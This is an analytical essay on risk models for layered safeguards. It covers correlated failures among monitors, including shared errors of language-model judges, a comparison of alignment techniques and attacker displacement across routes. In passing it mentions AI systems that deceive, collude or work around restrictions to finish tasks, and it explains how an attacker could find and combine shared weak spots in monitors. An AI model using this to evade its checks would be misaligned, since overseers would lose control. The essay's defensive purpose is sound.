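In the tied system from the weakest-link model, with routes of 10%, 10% and 2%, closing one of the tied routes is worth nothing only at c = 1, when a single failure always ends the attack. Closing it is worth 4.0 points at c = 0.5 and 8.8 points at c = 0. A team that found no single fix worth making would therefore want to know how sure it was of catching a failed attempt.

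### Do fixed probabilities mislead?

So far, each route has had a fixed probability, whatever the defender does or the attacker learns. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has long argued that this is a mistake when the attacker can think. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), he criticised a formula then used to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure against terrorists. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Summing this product over all targets gives an additive model in which the attacker, like the stray dog, picks a target with fixed odds.

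One of Cox's objections is that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms, which can reverse its rankings. Suppose route A works 5% of the time on most days but 55% of the time on one day in ten. Its average is 10%, so it ranks below a route that works 12% of the time every day. But A is much easier for an attacker that can recognise the 55% days and wait for them. Waiting also becomes more attractive as c rises, because a failed attempt does the attacker more harm. Better detection may then reduce risk by less than the table shows.

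In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) go further and argue that publishing or leaking an estimate can change what it estimates. An attacker who sees the defender's ranking of five possible attacks might avoid the top two, expecting them to be well defended, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The attacks the defender ranked most likely would then not happen. A less confident attacker might choose whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, and then a random ranking would predict the attack just as well as an expert one.

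Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The attacker can only carry out one. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. The conventional advice is to defend B, because it is more likely to succeed. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and turns to A if it wouldn't, defending B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. If the attacker's research could only shift the estimates slightly, so that B always remained more likely to succeed, defending B alone would be right.

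An attacker that can't do this research takes B and succeeds 60% of the time, which is the weakest-link answer. One that can research B succeeds 60% + 40% × 30% = 72% of the time, which equals 1 − (0.7 × 0.4), the additive answer. It still makes only one attempt, but the research helps it as much as a second attempt would. For the three routes, an attacker that could find out in advance which ones were open, without anybody noticing, would succeed 16.2% of the time even if one failed attempt would stop it. So c should cover everything an attacker does to find a usable route, and a developer that only watches for outright attempts may overestimate c.

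In this example, an attacker who can research both attacks is more dangerous by the measure that matters for a safety case, because the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. Brown and Cox say that the risk to the defender is lowest with this attacker, because some attacks then look hopeless and the chance of any attempt falls from 100% to 72%. Their conclusion is true of attempts, but every remaining attempt succeeds.

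Their strongest example concerns past data. Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 attacks, some by elite attackers and some by ordinary ones:

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences against A, but B is about twice as easy for both kinds of attacker. A looks worse only because most of the elite attackers chose it. If the new defences pushed all the A attacks over to B at these rates, successful attacks would rise from 615 to about 1,029. Whether real attackers would move like this is an empirical question. A developer could make the same mistake by pooling the results of strong and weak red teams.

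Barry Ezell, who had co-written a defence of probabilistic methods in 2010, replied with a colleague in a one-page letter, Ezell and Collins's *Letter to the Editor* (2011). According to Brown and Cox's answer, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Ezell and Collins objected that the limitations were already known, that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that "simple toy examples" didn't prove the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

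Brown and Cox's examples prove that the formula can mislead, but they don't show how often it does, since Brown and Cox picked the numbers. Ezell's reply about intelligence analysts is weaker, because the problem comes from what the attacker knows and the analysts don't. The dispute doesn't affect the use of fixed probabilities for accidents, and Brown and Cox accept them for natural hazards and engineered systems. The additive model therefore works well enough for an AI system that breaks something by mistake, but it works for one that looks for a way around its safeguards only if the developers also model how the system chooses its route.

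Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, proposes a two-level model instead. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence based on those predictions. The formula with c is a simple version of this model. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend listing the possibilities and choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad.

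A developer that can close only one of the three routes should close A, because that leaves the least risk at every value of c. The choice is harder if the same money would either close both B and C or halve the risk on A. Closing B and C leaves a 10% risk whatever c is. Halving the risk on A leaves 11.6% at c = 0, 7.8% at c = 0.5 and 5% at c = 1. A developer following the worst-case rule would therefore close B and C, which leaves 1.6 points less risk at c = 0 but five points more at c = 1. Halving the risk on A is better once c is above about 0.19, so a developer with decent evidence that it catches at least one failed attempt in four should ignore the worst case and work on A.

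## What changes when several safeguards share a weakness?

Route A has two layers, one that fails 50% of the time and one that fails 20% of the time. So far we have assumed that they fail independently, which lets 10% of attempts through. The same failure rates can also produce other results. If the better layer fails only when the weaker one does too, the weaker layer never stops anything the better one lets through, and 20% of attempts succeed. If the two layers never fail together, no attempt succeeds.

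A shared weakness can make one fix worth more and another worth less. If route A actually works 20% of the time, closing it gains 15 percentage points in the weakest-link model instead of 5. But cutting the weaker layer's failure rate from 50% to 30% might gain nothing, because that 30% could still include every attempt that the better layer misses.

### The Swiss cheese picture

Defence in depth comes from military strategy and is now a standard principle in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese model" represents each protection as a slice of cheese whose holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. According to Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals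 to it in its plans against misuse.

Dung and Mai give an example with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail at once in one of every ten billion attempts. If the layers all fail in exactly the same situations, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

Testing can't show which of these figures is closer to the truth. To support a claim of one failure in ten billion with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30 billion trials without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that redundant software components fail independently at very low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

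### Why separately built layers still fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that layers built by separate teams generally don't fail independently. The paper is about systems in which several programs, written separately to the same specification, vote on the answer, but its argument also applies to safeguards.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a layer misses an attempt in situation x, where the layer is a random pick from all those that developers might build for the job. Two layers built separately are independent within any one situation, so the chance that both miss in situation x is θ(x)². The overall chance is the average of θ(x)² across situations. The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

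**chance that both layers miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across situations**

The variance is zero only if every situation is equally difficult. Otherwise, the layers fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Keeping the teams apart doesn't solve this, because the derivation already assumes they work separately. The failures overlap because some situations are hard for everybody.

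For example, suppose each of two layers misses 2% of attempts in nine situations out of ten, and 82% in the tenth. Each layer then misses 10% on average, so if they failed independently, both would miss 1% of attempts. The variance in the miss rate across situations adds 5.76 percentage points, so both actually miss about 6.8%. Nearly all of this comes from the hard situation, where both layers miss 67% of attempts.

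| Change | Both (or all) layers miss, situation arises by chance | Both (or all) layers miss, attacker picks the hard situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 67% |
| Remove all of one layer's misses in the easy situations | 6.7% | 67% |
| Halve one layer's misses in the hard situation | 3.4% | 34% |
| Add a third layer of the same kind | 5.5% | 55% |
| Add a layer that misses half of attempts in every situation | 3.4% | 34% |

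Removing one layer's misses in the easy situation lowers its average miss rate from 10% to 8.2%. A team that tests the layer by itself would see solid progress, but the joint miss rate hardly falls because the other layer already catches 98% of those attempts. Taking the same 1.8 points off the average by catching more attempts in the hard situation would lower the joint miss rate by 41 times as much, because the other layer misses 82% of attempts there and only 2% in the easy situation.

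Adding more layers of the same kind adds little protection. Even ten of them would leave a joint miss rate of 1.4%, compared with one in ten billion if they failed independently. In the last row of the table, a layer that misses half of all attempts lowers the risk more than one that misses a tenth, because it works as well in the hard situation as anywhere else. Dung and Mai similarly argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses often deserves more research effort than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

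The last column is for an attacker that can recognise the hard situation and wait for it, like the one in Cox's objection to fixed probabilities. This attacker gets through two times in three, even though each of the two layers has an average miss rate of 10%.

### Evidence from programs and security products

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference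 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found were in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The programmers came from two universities, and all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both, so sharing a university didn't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. They also suggest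 that debugging may remove the mistakes that only one programmer made and leave the common ones. If so, ordinary testing would make the surviving failures more correlated.

Redundancy still helped in the experiment. By the published counts, a typical program failed in about 700 cases out of a million, and a typical pair failed together in about 13. The pair was therefore about 50 times more reliable than one program, but it would have been about 2,000 times more reliable if the failures had been independent. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that some critics had misdescribed it. The experiment tested only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures, and used a single small problem. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other problems.

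Commercial security products show a similar pattern. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) analysed tests by NSS Labs of 37 products from 24 vendors, using up to 1,711 exploits (software or data that takes advantage of a vulnerability). On average, a single firewall or intrusion-prevention device missed 5.8% of exploits, and two together missed 0.8%. If the misses were independent, two together would miss roughly 0.3%. For software that protects individual computers, the miss rate fell from 45.4% for one product to 26.0% for two, compared with roughly 21% under independence, although this test used only 43 exploits.

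Only 3% of 606 pairs of products caught everything. Frei attributed this to most vendors relying on the same sources of research on threats and vulnerabilities. In the 2013 firewall tests, eight exploits got past all nine devices, eWEEK reported. Frei still recommended layering products, but told companies to choose combinations based on what each product misses instead of at random.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues found a more favourable result in *Diversity for Security* (2011). They sent 1,599 malware samples to 32 antivirus engines daily for up to 30 days, then excluded the six worst engines to avoid exaggerating the benefit of combining engines. None of the remaining 26 caught every sample every day on its own, but 25% of pairs did, as did 52% of groups of three, 87% of groups of five and every group of 15.

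These samples were probably easier to detect than the threats a defender worries about most, because the scanning service sent every sample to the antivirus companies, which could then update their products. The study also used no harmless files, so it couldn't measure false alarms, which increase when any one of 15 engines can raise an alert. Even so, it shows that the benefit of layers depends on the particular products and threats, so developers need to measure it.

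### Do language models share their mistakes?

AI developers often use one language model to check another. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that cheap AI-written code has also revived interest in running several versions of a program. Both practices work best if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies with different designs.

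*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the accuracy of the models being judged. A monitor that resembles the model it watches might be too lenient in the same way, although the paper tested judgements of exam answers, not of harmful actions.

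With more than two checkers, the most important figure is how often all of them are wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Kohli estimated the panel's worth with a formula from survey statistics:

**effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)**

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many similar judges join, the number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independence would predict less than 0.1%. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, on sentences that people themselves sometimes found ambiguous.

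When Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. This doesn't count against Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which a difficult situation is one where the layers often fail, even if it looks easy to a person.

Knowing how often each pair of safeguards fails together isn't enough to predict how often a larger group will. Suppose three safeguards each miss half of all attempts, and any two of them miss a quarter of attempts together. With those same figures, all three could miss together on anywhere from none to 25% of attempts. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this in general and then tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the errors of every pair predicted 2.3%. The observed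 figure rests on only 17 problems, so it is imprecise, but Chen found a similar excess in programming tasks.

Some of the discouraging results about panels concern majority voting, which most safeguards don't use. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If a single objection is enough to stop an action, the checkers fail only when all of them miss the problem, which here would be 1.6% of the time. But this rule also causes more false alarms. Nine monitors that each independently flag 1% of harmless actions will together flag about 9%.

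Developers might hope to reduce shared errors by taking the monitor from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If the two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, then

**chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the extra overlap. In one version of the test, which read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, using different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the chance that both checkers accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a more accurate checker helps more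 than one from another family.

That advice suits checkers that are often wrong, as these were. If two checkers each miss 20% of problems, a correlation of 0.26 between their errors roughly doubles the rate at which both miss the same problem, compared with independent errors. If each misses 1%, the same correlation raises the joint miss rate 27-fold, from 0.01% to 0.27%. As checkers become more reliable, shared errors make up more of the remaining risk, so reducing the overlap becomes more important.

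Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they share a mistake. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' written answers agreed on were false, depending on the dataset. The method could guarantee that at least 2% to 11% were false. It can't detect a shared error when both checkers consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

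### Comparing seven alignment techniques

Nobody can yet measure how often today's alignment techniques would fail together on much more capable systems, so Dung and Mai tried to reason it out. They used the literature to judge which of seven techniques might fail under each of seven conditions.

Their seven conditions are:

- developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
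- models learn to deceive early in training
- AI systems collude with each other
- training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging a task is not much easier than doing it
- models generalise dangerously from their safety training

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that threaten it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards high ratings | 5 | 0 |
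| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result | 2 | 0 |
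| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and answers questions but has no goals of its own | 1 | 2 |

Five of the seven conditions threaten human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training alike. These are also the cheapest techniques and the easiest to fit into current training, so a company that stacks them may get much less protection than it would from three independent safeguards. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. That condition threatens every technique in the comparison except Scientist AI.

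Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it supports only modest conclusions. A mark in their table means a technique has a "non-negligible" chance of failing under some condition. That chance could be 2% or 80%, so two techniques with the same mark might rarely fail together. The paper also contradicts itself in places. The table has no marks for deception or collusion against iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would give it four marks. The paper also leaves out monitoring and other control measures, which might still work after every alignment technique has failed.

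### One strong layer or several weaker ones?

Some critics of defence in depth would rather put a limited budget into one very secure layer. They argue that a capable enough attacker can get through any number of mediocre defences with little extra effort. A company can install every consumer firewall and antivirus program on the market and still not keep out a government's hackers.

The worked example supports them. Suppose the developer can build either two layers that miss 10% of attempts each or one layer that misses 1%. If the two weaker layers fail independently, together they also miss 1%, so the options are equally good. If both are weak in the same hard situation, together they miss 6.8%, and the single strong layer is far better. The strong layer also does better against an attacker who can choose the situation. Even if all its misses fall in the hard situation, it misses only 10%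 of attempts there, compared with 67% for the pair.

This assumes that the developer is right about the strong layer. Suppose every layer, strong or weak, has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that makes it useless. The strong layer's average miss rate is then about 6.0%. Two weaker layers that otherwise fail independently have a combined miss rate of 2.1% if their mistakes are also independent. If they instead share a single 5% chance of a mistake that disables both, their combined miss rate is also 6.0%, no better than the strong layer's.

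The case for a second layer is strongest when developers can't be sure that the first one works, as is usually the case in AI safety. But the second layer has to rest on different assumptions than the first. Engineers in other fields usually add a backup to a strong barrier instead of weakening the barrier to free up resources for the backup, and AI developers should do the same where they have the resources.

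Another objection is that extra layers make a system more complicated. They can interfere with one another, give an attacker more software to exploit, and make the whole system harder to understand. Knight and Leveson mention that redundancy can even make hardware less reliable, because there are more parts to fail.

The size of this problem depends on what the new layer adds. In the worked example, a third layer of the same kind lowers the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. If that layer also needs broad access to the system, it opens a new route to failure. In the additive model, the layer does more harm than good if the new route works more than about 1.3% of the time. In the weakest-link model, the new route does no harm unless it is easier than the easiest one already open. A layer that mostly catches what the others already catch is therefore a poor choice if it brings any new weakness.

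### Does an intelligent attacker make correlation irrelevant?

The strongest criticism of relying on measured correlations is that they describe ordinary failures, while an intelligent attacker can make safeguards fail together on purpose. On this view, how often two layers happen to miss the same attempts in a test hardly matters. In the studies of shared errors, no model was trying to get anything past its checkers.

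The criticism is right about averages. A joint miss rate of 6.8% means little if the attacker can choose the situation where it is 67%. But the rate gets that high only because both layers are weak in the same situation. Suppose instead that they are weak in different situations, so that wherever one misses 82%, the other misses 2%. Each still misses 10% on average, but the joint miss rate is 0.36%, below the 1% that independence would give. An attacker that picks the best situation succeeds only 1.6% of the time.

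When two safeguards share a weakness, developers could make the system much safer by changing one so that its weak spot no longer overlaps with the other's, even if neither safeguard's average miss rate improves. Assessing each safeguard separately would show no benefit from this fix.

Although the two layers almost never failed together in ordinary use, the attacker may be able to create a new situation that combines both weaknesses. If it can, its chance of success returns to 67%. Whether it can depends on whether the weaknesses can occur at the same time. A bank might have a guard who dozes at night and a camera that can't see in the dark, and a burglar who comes at night benefits from both. If the bank replaces the camera with a time lock that opens only during office hours, the burglar can no longer exploit both weaknesses at once, because the lock stays shut at night when the guard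 dozes.

An attacker also needs to know where the weak spots are, and may give itself away while looking for them. This is a good reason to limit what an AI system can learn about its safeguards, but it doesn't justify leaving a known shared weakness in place. Red teams should attack the layers together as well as one at a time, because separate tests can't show whether an attacker could create a situation where two weak spots occur together.

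## Do attackers move to another route, and can that make matters worse?

Most groups of real attackers include some who will try another route when one is blocked and some who will give up. Criminologists call the move to another target or method displacement, and a fix that causes enough of it may not be worth making.

Let s be the displacement share, meaning the fraction of blocked attempts that attackers make on another route instead. Suppose an attempt on the closed route would have succeeded with probability p₁ and done harm h₁ if it did, and that the figures for the other route are p₂ and h₂. Then

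**gain per blocked attempt = p₁h₁ − s·p₂h₂**

The first term is the harm the fix prevents, and the second is the harm it moves elsewhere. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on route A, which works 10% of the time, while route B works 5% of the time and does equal harm. Closing A reduces successes by 10 if nobody moves to B (s = 0), by 7.5 if half the attempts move (s = 0.5), and by 5 if they all do (s = 1). The last case is the weakest-link model. In Böhme and Moore's version, s stays at 1 as long as some open threat is profitable, then drops to 0.

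### How a fix can increase the harm

Now suppose that a success on B does four times as much harm as one on A, and that 80% of the blocked attempts move to B. If a success on A counts as one unit of harm, closing A prevents 10 units per 100 attempts. The 80 attempts that move succeed four times on average and cause 16 units, so the fix increases total harm by six units. With these numbers, the fix increases harm whenever more than half of the blocked attempts move. In general, it does so when s is greater than p₁h₁/(p₂h₂).

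If an attempt on B does more harm on average than one on A, an attacker that knew this and wanted to do as much harm as possible would have used B from the start, and closing A would change nothing. Closing a route never increases the harm from such an attacker, because the best option left can't be better than the best one before. Displacement makes matters worse only if the attacker wants something other than maximum harm or doesn't know its options well.

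Attackers often have reasons to use route A even when route B would do more damage. A thief wants money and may not care what other harm the theft does to the victim. An AI agent that works around a restriction to finish a task may consider only what gets the task done. An attacker who cares only about success prefers A, with a 10% chance of success, to B, with a 5% chance, however much damage B does. Other attackers use A out of habit, or don't learn of B until A is closed and they look for another route. B may also need skills or equipment that nobody would pay for while A was open. Some fixes also reveal a flaw to attackers, as software patches can.

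### Chip and PIN

Between 2004 and 2006, British shops switched from signatures to chip cards and PINs for card payments. Fraud in face-to-face purchases fell from £219 million to £72 million. Over the same period, "card-not-present" fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, rose from about £150 million to more than £210 million. APACS, the payments industry's association, thought Chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK*.

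If displaced fraudsters caused the whole increase, they won back a little over 40p of every pound that the new system took from them. The losses reflect only the product of s, p₂ and h₂, so s need not have been 0.4. Perhaps half of the fraudsters moved online and did almost as well there, or perhaps all of them moved and did less than half as well.

Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because people were shopping online much more. Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK* reports that online card payments had grown fivefold in the five years to 2004. *FRAUD ABROAD DRIVES UP CREDIT CARD LOSES* (2007), a blog's copy of an APACS press release, says that fraud took 0.7% of online card spending in 2004 and 0.5% in 2006, so the rate was lower after Chip and PIN than before it. Displacement is still possible, since the rate might have fallen further if the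 fraudsters had stayed in the shops. But the two totals alone don't show how much of the increase came from displacement.

The comparison also misses fraudsters who went abroad. Criminals copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries that hadn't adopted chips. This fraud nearly doubled in the two years to 2008, according to MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*. A better measure is all card fraud as a share of all card spending. That share fell from 0.141% in 2004 to 0.095% in 2006, according to Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls*. By 2008 it was back up to 0.12%, which erased roughly half of the early gain. Anyone who judged the fix in 2006 would have overrated it, because some of the displacement hadn't happened yet.

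The later figures are better. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts face-to-face fraud at £86.3 million for 2025, still far below its 2004 level even before adjusting for inflation. More than half of it involved contactless payments. Losses from counterfeit cards had fallen from £129.7 million in 2004 to £4.7 million. UK Finance credits the spread of chips around the world, which left criminals with fewer places to use a copied stripe. The first countries to adopt chips pushed some of the fraud to countries without them, and that route closed as those countries adopted chips too. Card-not-present fraud was £423.5 million, or 71% of all card fraud, but total card fraud had fallen to 0.057% of spending.

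Criminals have been stealing more by persuading victims to send the money themselves. Losses from these scams rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, while losses from payments the customer never authorised fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million.

Even within these scams, losses have shifted from one type to another. In 2020, more than half came from criminals posing as someone the victim meant to pay, such as a bank or a solicitor. That share is now just under a quarter. Banks can often catch such a payment by checking whether the name matches the account. The check is much less useful against a fake investment, where the victim intends to pay the person who gets the money. Losses from investment scams reached a record £221.5 million.

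The average investment scam cost its victim almost £15,000, compared with £158 for the average card fraud. One extra investment scam therefore cancels out the savings from preventing about 94 card frauds. That is before counting refunds, and banks refund nearly all card fraud losses but returned only 48% of the money lost to investment scams. If better card security drove a small share of card thieves to investment scams, it could have done more harm than good. It's far from clear that thieves did switch, because running an investment scam takes different skills from using a stolen card. Victims may also take years to realise they have been scammed, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began much earlier.

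### Spammers and phishers

On 11 November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers included criminals. The criminals lost contact with six large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and spam around the world fell to as little as a third of its earlier volume. By the second half of March 2009, spam was back at its old level, according to measurements by Google's Postini division (Hines, 2009, *Google*). *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that volume had recovered, even though there were fewer spammers.

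So s was low in November and close to 1 by March. If spam rose steadily from a third of its normal volume back to normal over that time, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam at the normal volume. That is a real gain from one decision by two companies, but much smaller than it looked in the first week.

The returning spammers were also building decentralised botnets, which had no central computers to disconnect. DV Hardware's *Spam levels back to 94 percent of all e-mail* quotes a Mr Swidler, who thought it unlikely that another shutdown would have such a dramatic effect. Leaving McColo alone to keep the spammers on a fragile system would have helped only if the providers were willing to break that system at some point. They might have done better to wait until they could disconnect several hosts at once, though every week of waiting would have meant another week of full-volume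 spam.

Phishers, who set up fake websites to steal passwords and card details, have repeatedly changed where they get their web addresses. In December 2009, the organisation that runs China's .cn addresses tightened its rules, and Russian .ru addresses soon replaced them in spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spammers move from China to Russia* (2010). A larger case began in January 2023, when Freenom, a company that gave away addresses under five country codes such as .tk, stopped registering them. In earlier years, 14% of phishing attacks worldwide had used these addresses, according to the consultancy Interisle.

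Interisle Consulting Group's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) records a sharp drop in phishing addresses that February and an apparent recovery by the following January. Many phishers had bought cheap addresses with new endings, whose share of all phishing addresses rose from 25% to 42% in a year. Others opened free accounts with companies that host small websites under their own names, and attacks from these accounts rose by 51% to about 455,000. Total attacks rose by 3%, the smallest increase since the firm began counting in 2020. Losing Freenom may have slowed the phishers down, but Interisle says it can't tell whether that was the reason.

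Interisle also finds less phishing under country-code domains whose registries check their customers more carefully. That's useful to those registries, but the pattern would be the same if the checks had only sent the phishers elsewhere.

The free accounts may be a worse problem than the addresses they replaced. Krebs on Security's *Why Phishers Love New TLDs Like .shop, .top and .xyz* (2024) notes that attacks from them can be tough to stop. Blocking a host's whole address would also block its honest customers. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) reports that company networks often trust these addresses automatically because a well-known firm owns them. If so, p₂ could be higher than p₁, and phishers had been using Freenom because it was free and familiar, not because it worked best. Phishers have also kept moving. Strutt and Piscitello found that phishing from free accounts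 fell in their 2025 study, largely because there was less of it on Google's Blogspot, and grew again in 2026 on other hosts.

### Airport metal detectors

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in the early 1970s, after a series of hijackings. *Testing a rational choice model* found that new hijacking attempts then became less likely. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of attacks from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical model in which each kind of attack can affect the others. They concluded that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricade themselves in with hostages. Similarly, fortifying embassies led to fewer sieges and, in the long run, more assassinations.

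CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime-prevention measures, describes a review that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security was associated with about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds, with no statistically significant change in the total. This doesn't establish that other attacks fully replaced the hijackings, because the total may still have changed by an amount the review couldn't detect. Four of the five studies also used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are largely analyses of the same history rather than independent evidence.

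Counting attacks also treats h₁ and h₂ as equal. A hijacking can endanger a hundred or more passengers, while a kidnapping may have a single victim, so replacing six hijackings with seven kidnappings might be a large improvement. Replacing them with assassinations is harder to judge, since an assassin always means to kill and a hijacker may only want to bargain. Criminologists would call the first change "benign" displacement because the replacement crimes are less serious. They call displacement "malign" when the replacement crimes are more serious.

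Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, looked only at groups that had attacked aircraft or airports before the detectors arrived, so any change was more likely to be a response to the detectors. Some other kinds of attack became more common and others less common. The decreases would be surprising if terrorists simply substituted one method for another.

### Why crime often doesn't move

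Outside terrorism and online fraud, the evidence for displacement is much weaker than most people expect. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. These studies included more than 500 separate checks for displacement or for its opposite, the spread of benefits to targets that nobody had protected. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results:

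| What might have changed | Number of checks | Found displacement | Found a spread of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These percentages measure how often researchers saw any sign of displacement, however small, not how much was displaced. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement to nearby places was smaller on average than the gain from the measure.

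The review's implications for a system with several routes are less clear. The overall balance between displacement and the spread of benefits depends on the checks of place, which supply 100 of the 152 cases where benefits spread. In the other four rows combined, displacement is more common than the spread of benefits, at 28% against 17%. A change of route is most like a change of method, which only 49 checks examined. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns in *Appendix A* that many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer. Researchers can easily miss displacement if offenders move to another city, or to a crime that victims seldom report.

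Even so, the review is good evidence that s is not always 1. Some offenders stop because the alternative isn't worth the trouble. After banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies at the machines fell, with no sign of a move to other kinds of robbery. In a study Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43% of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

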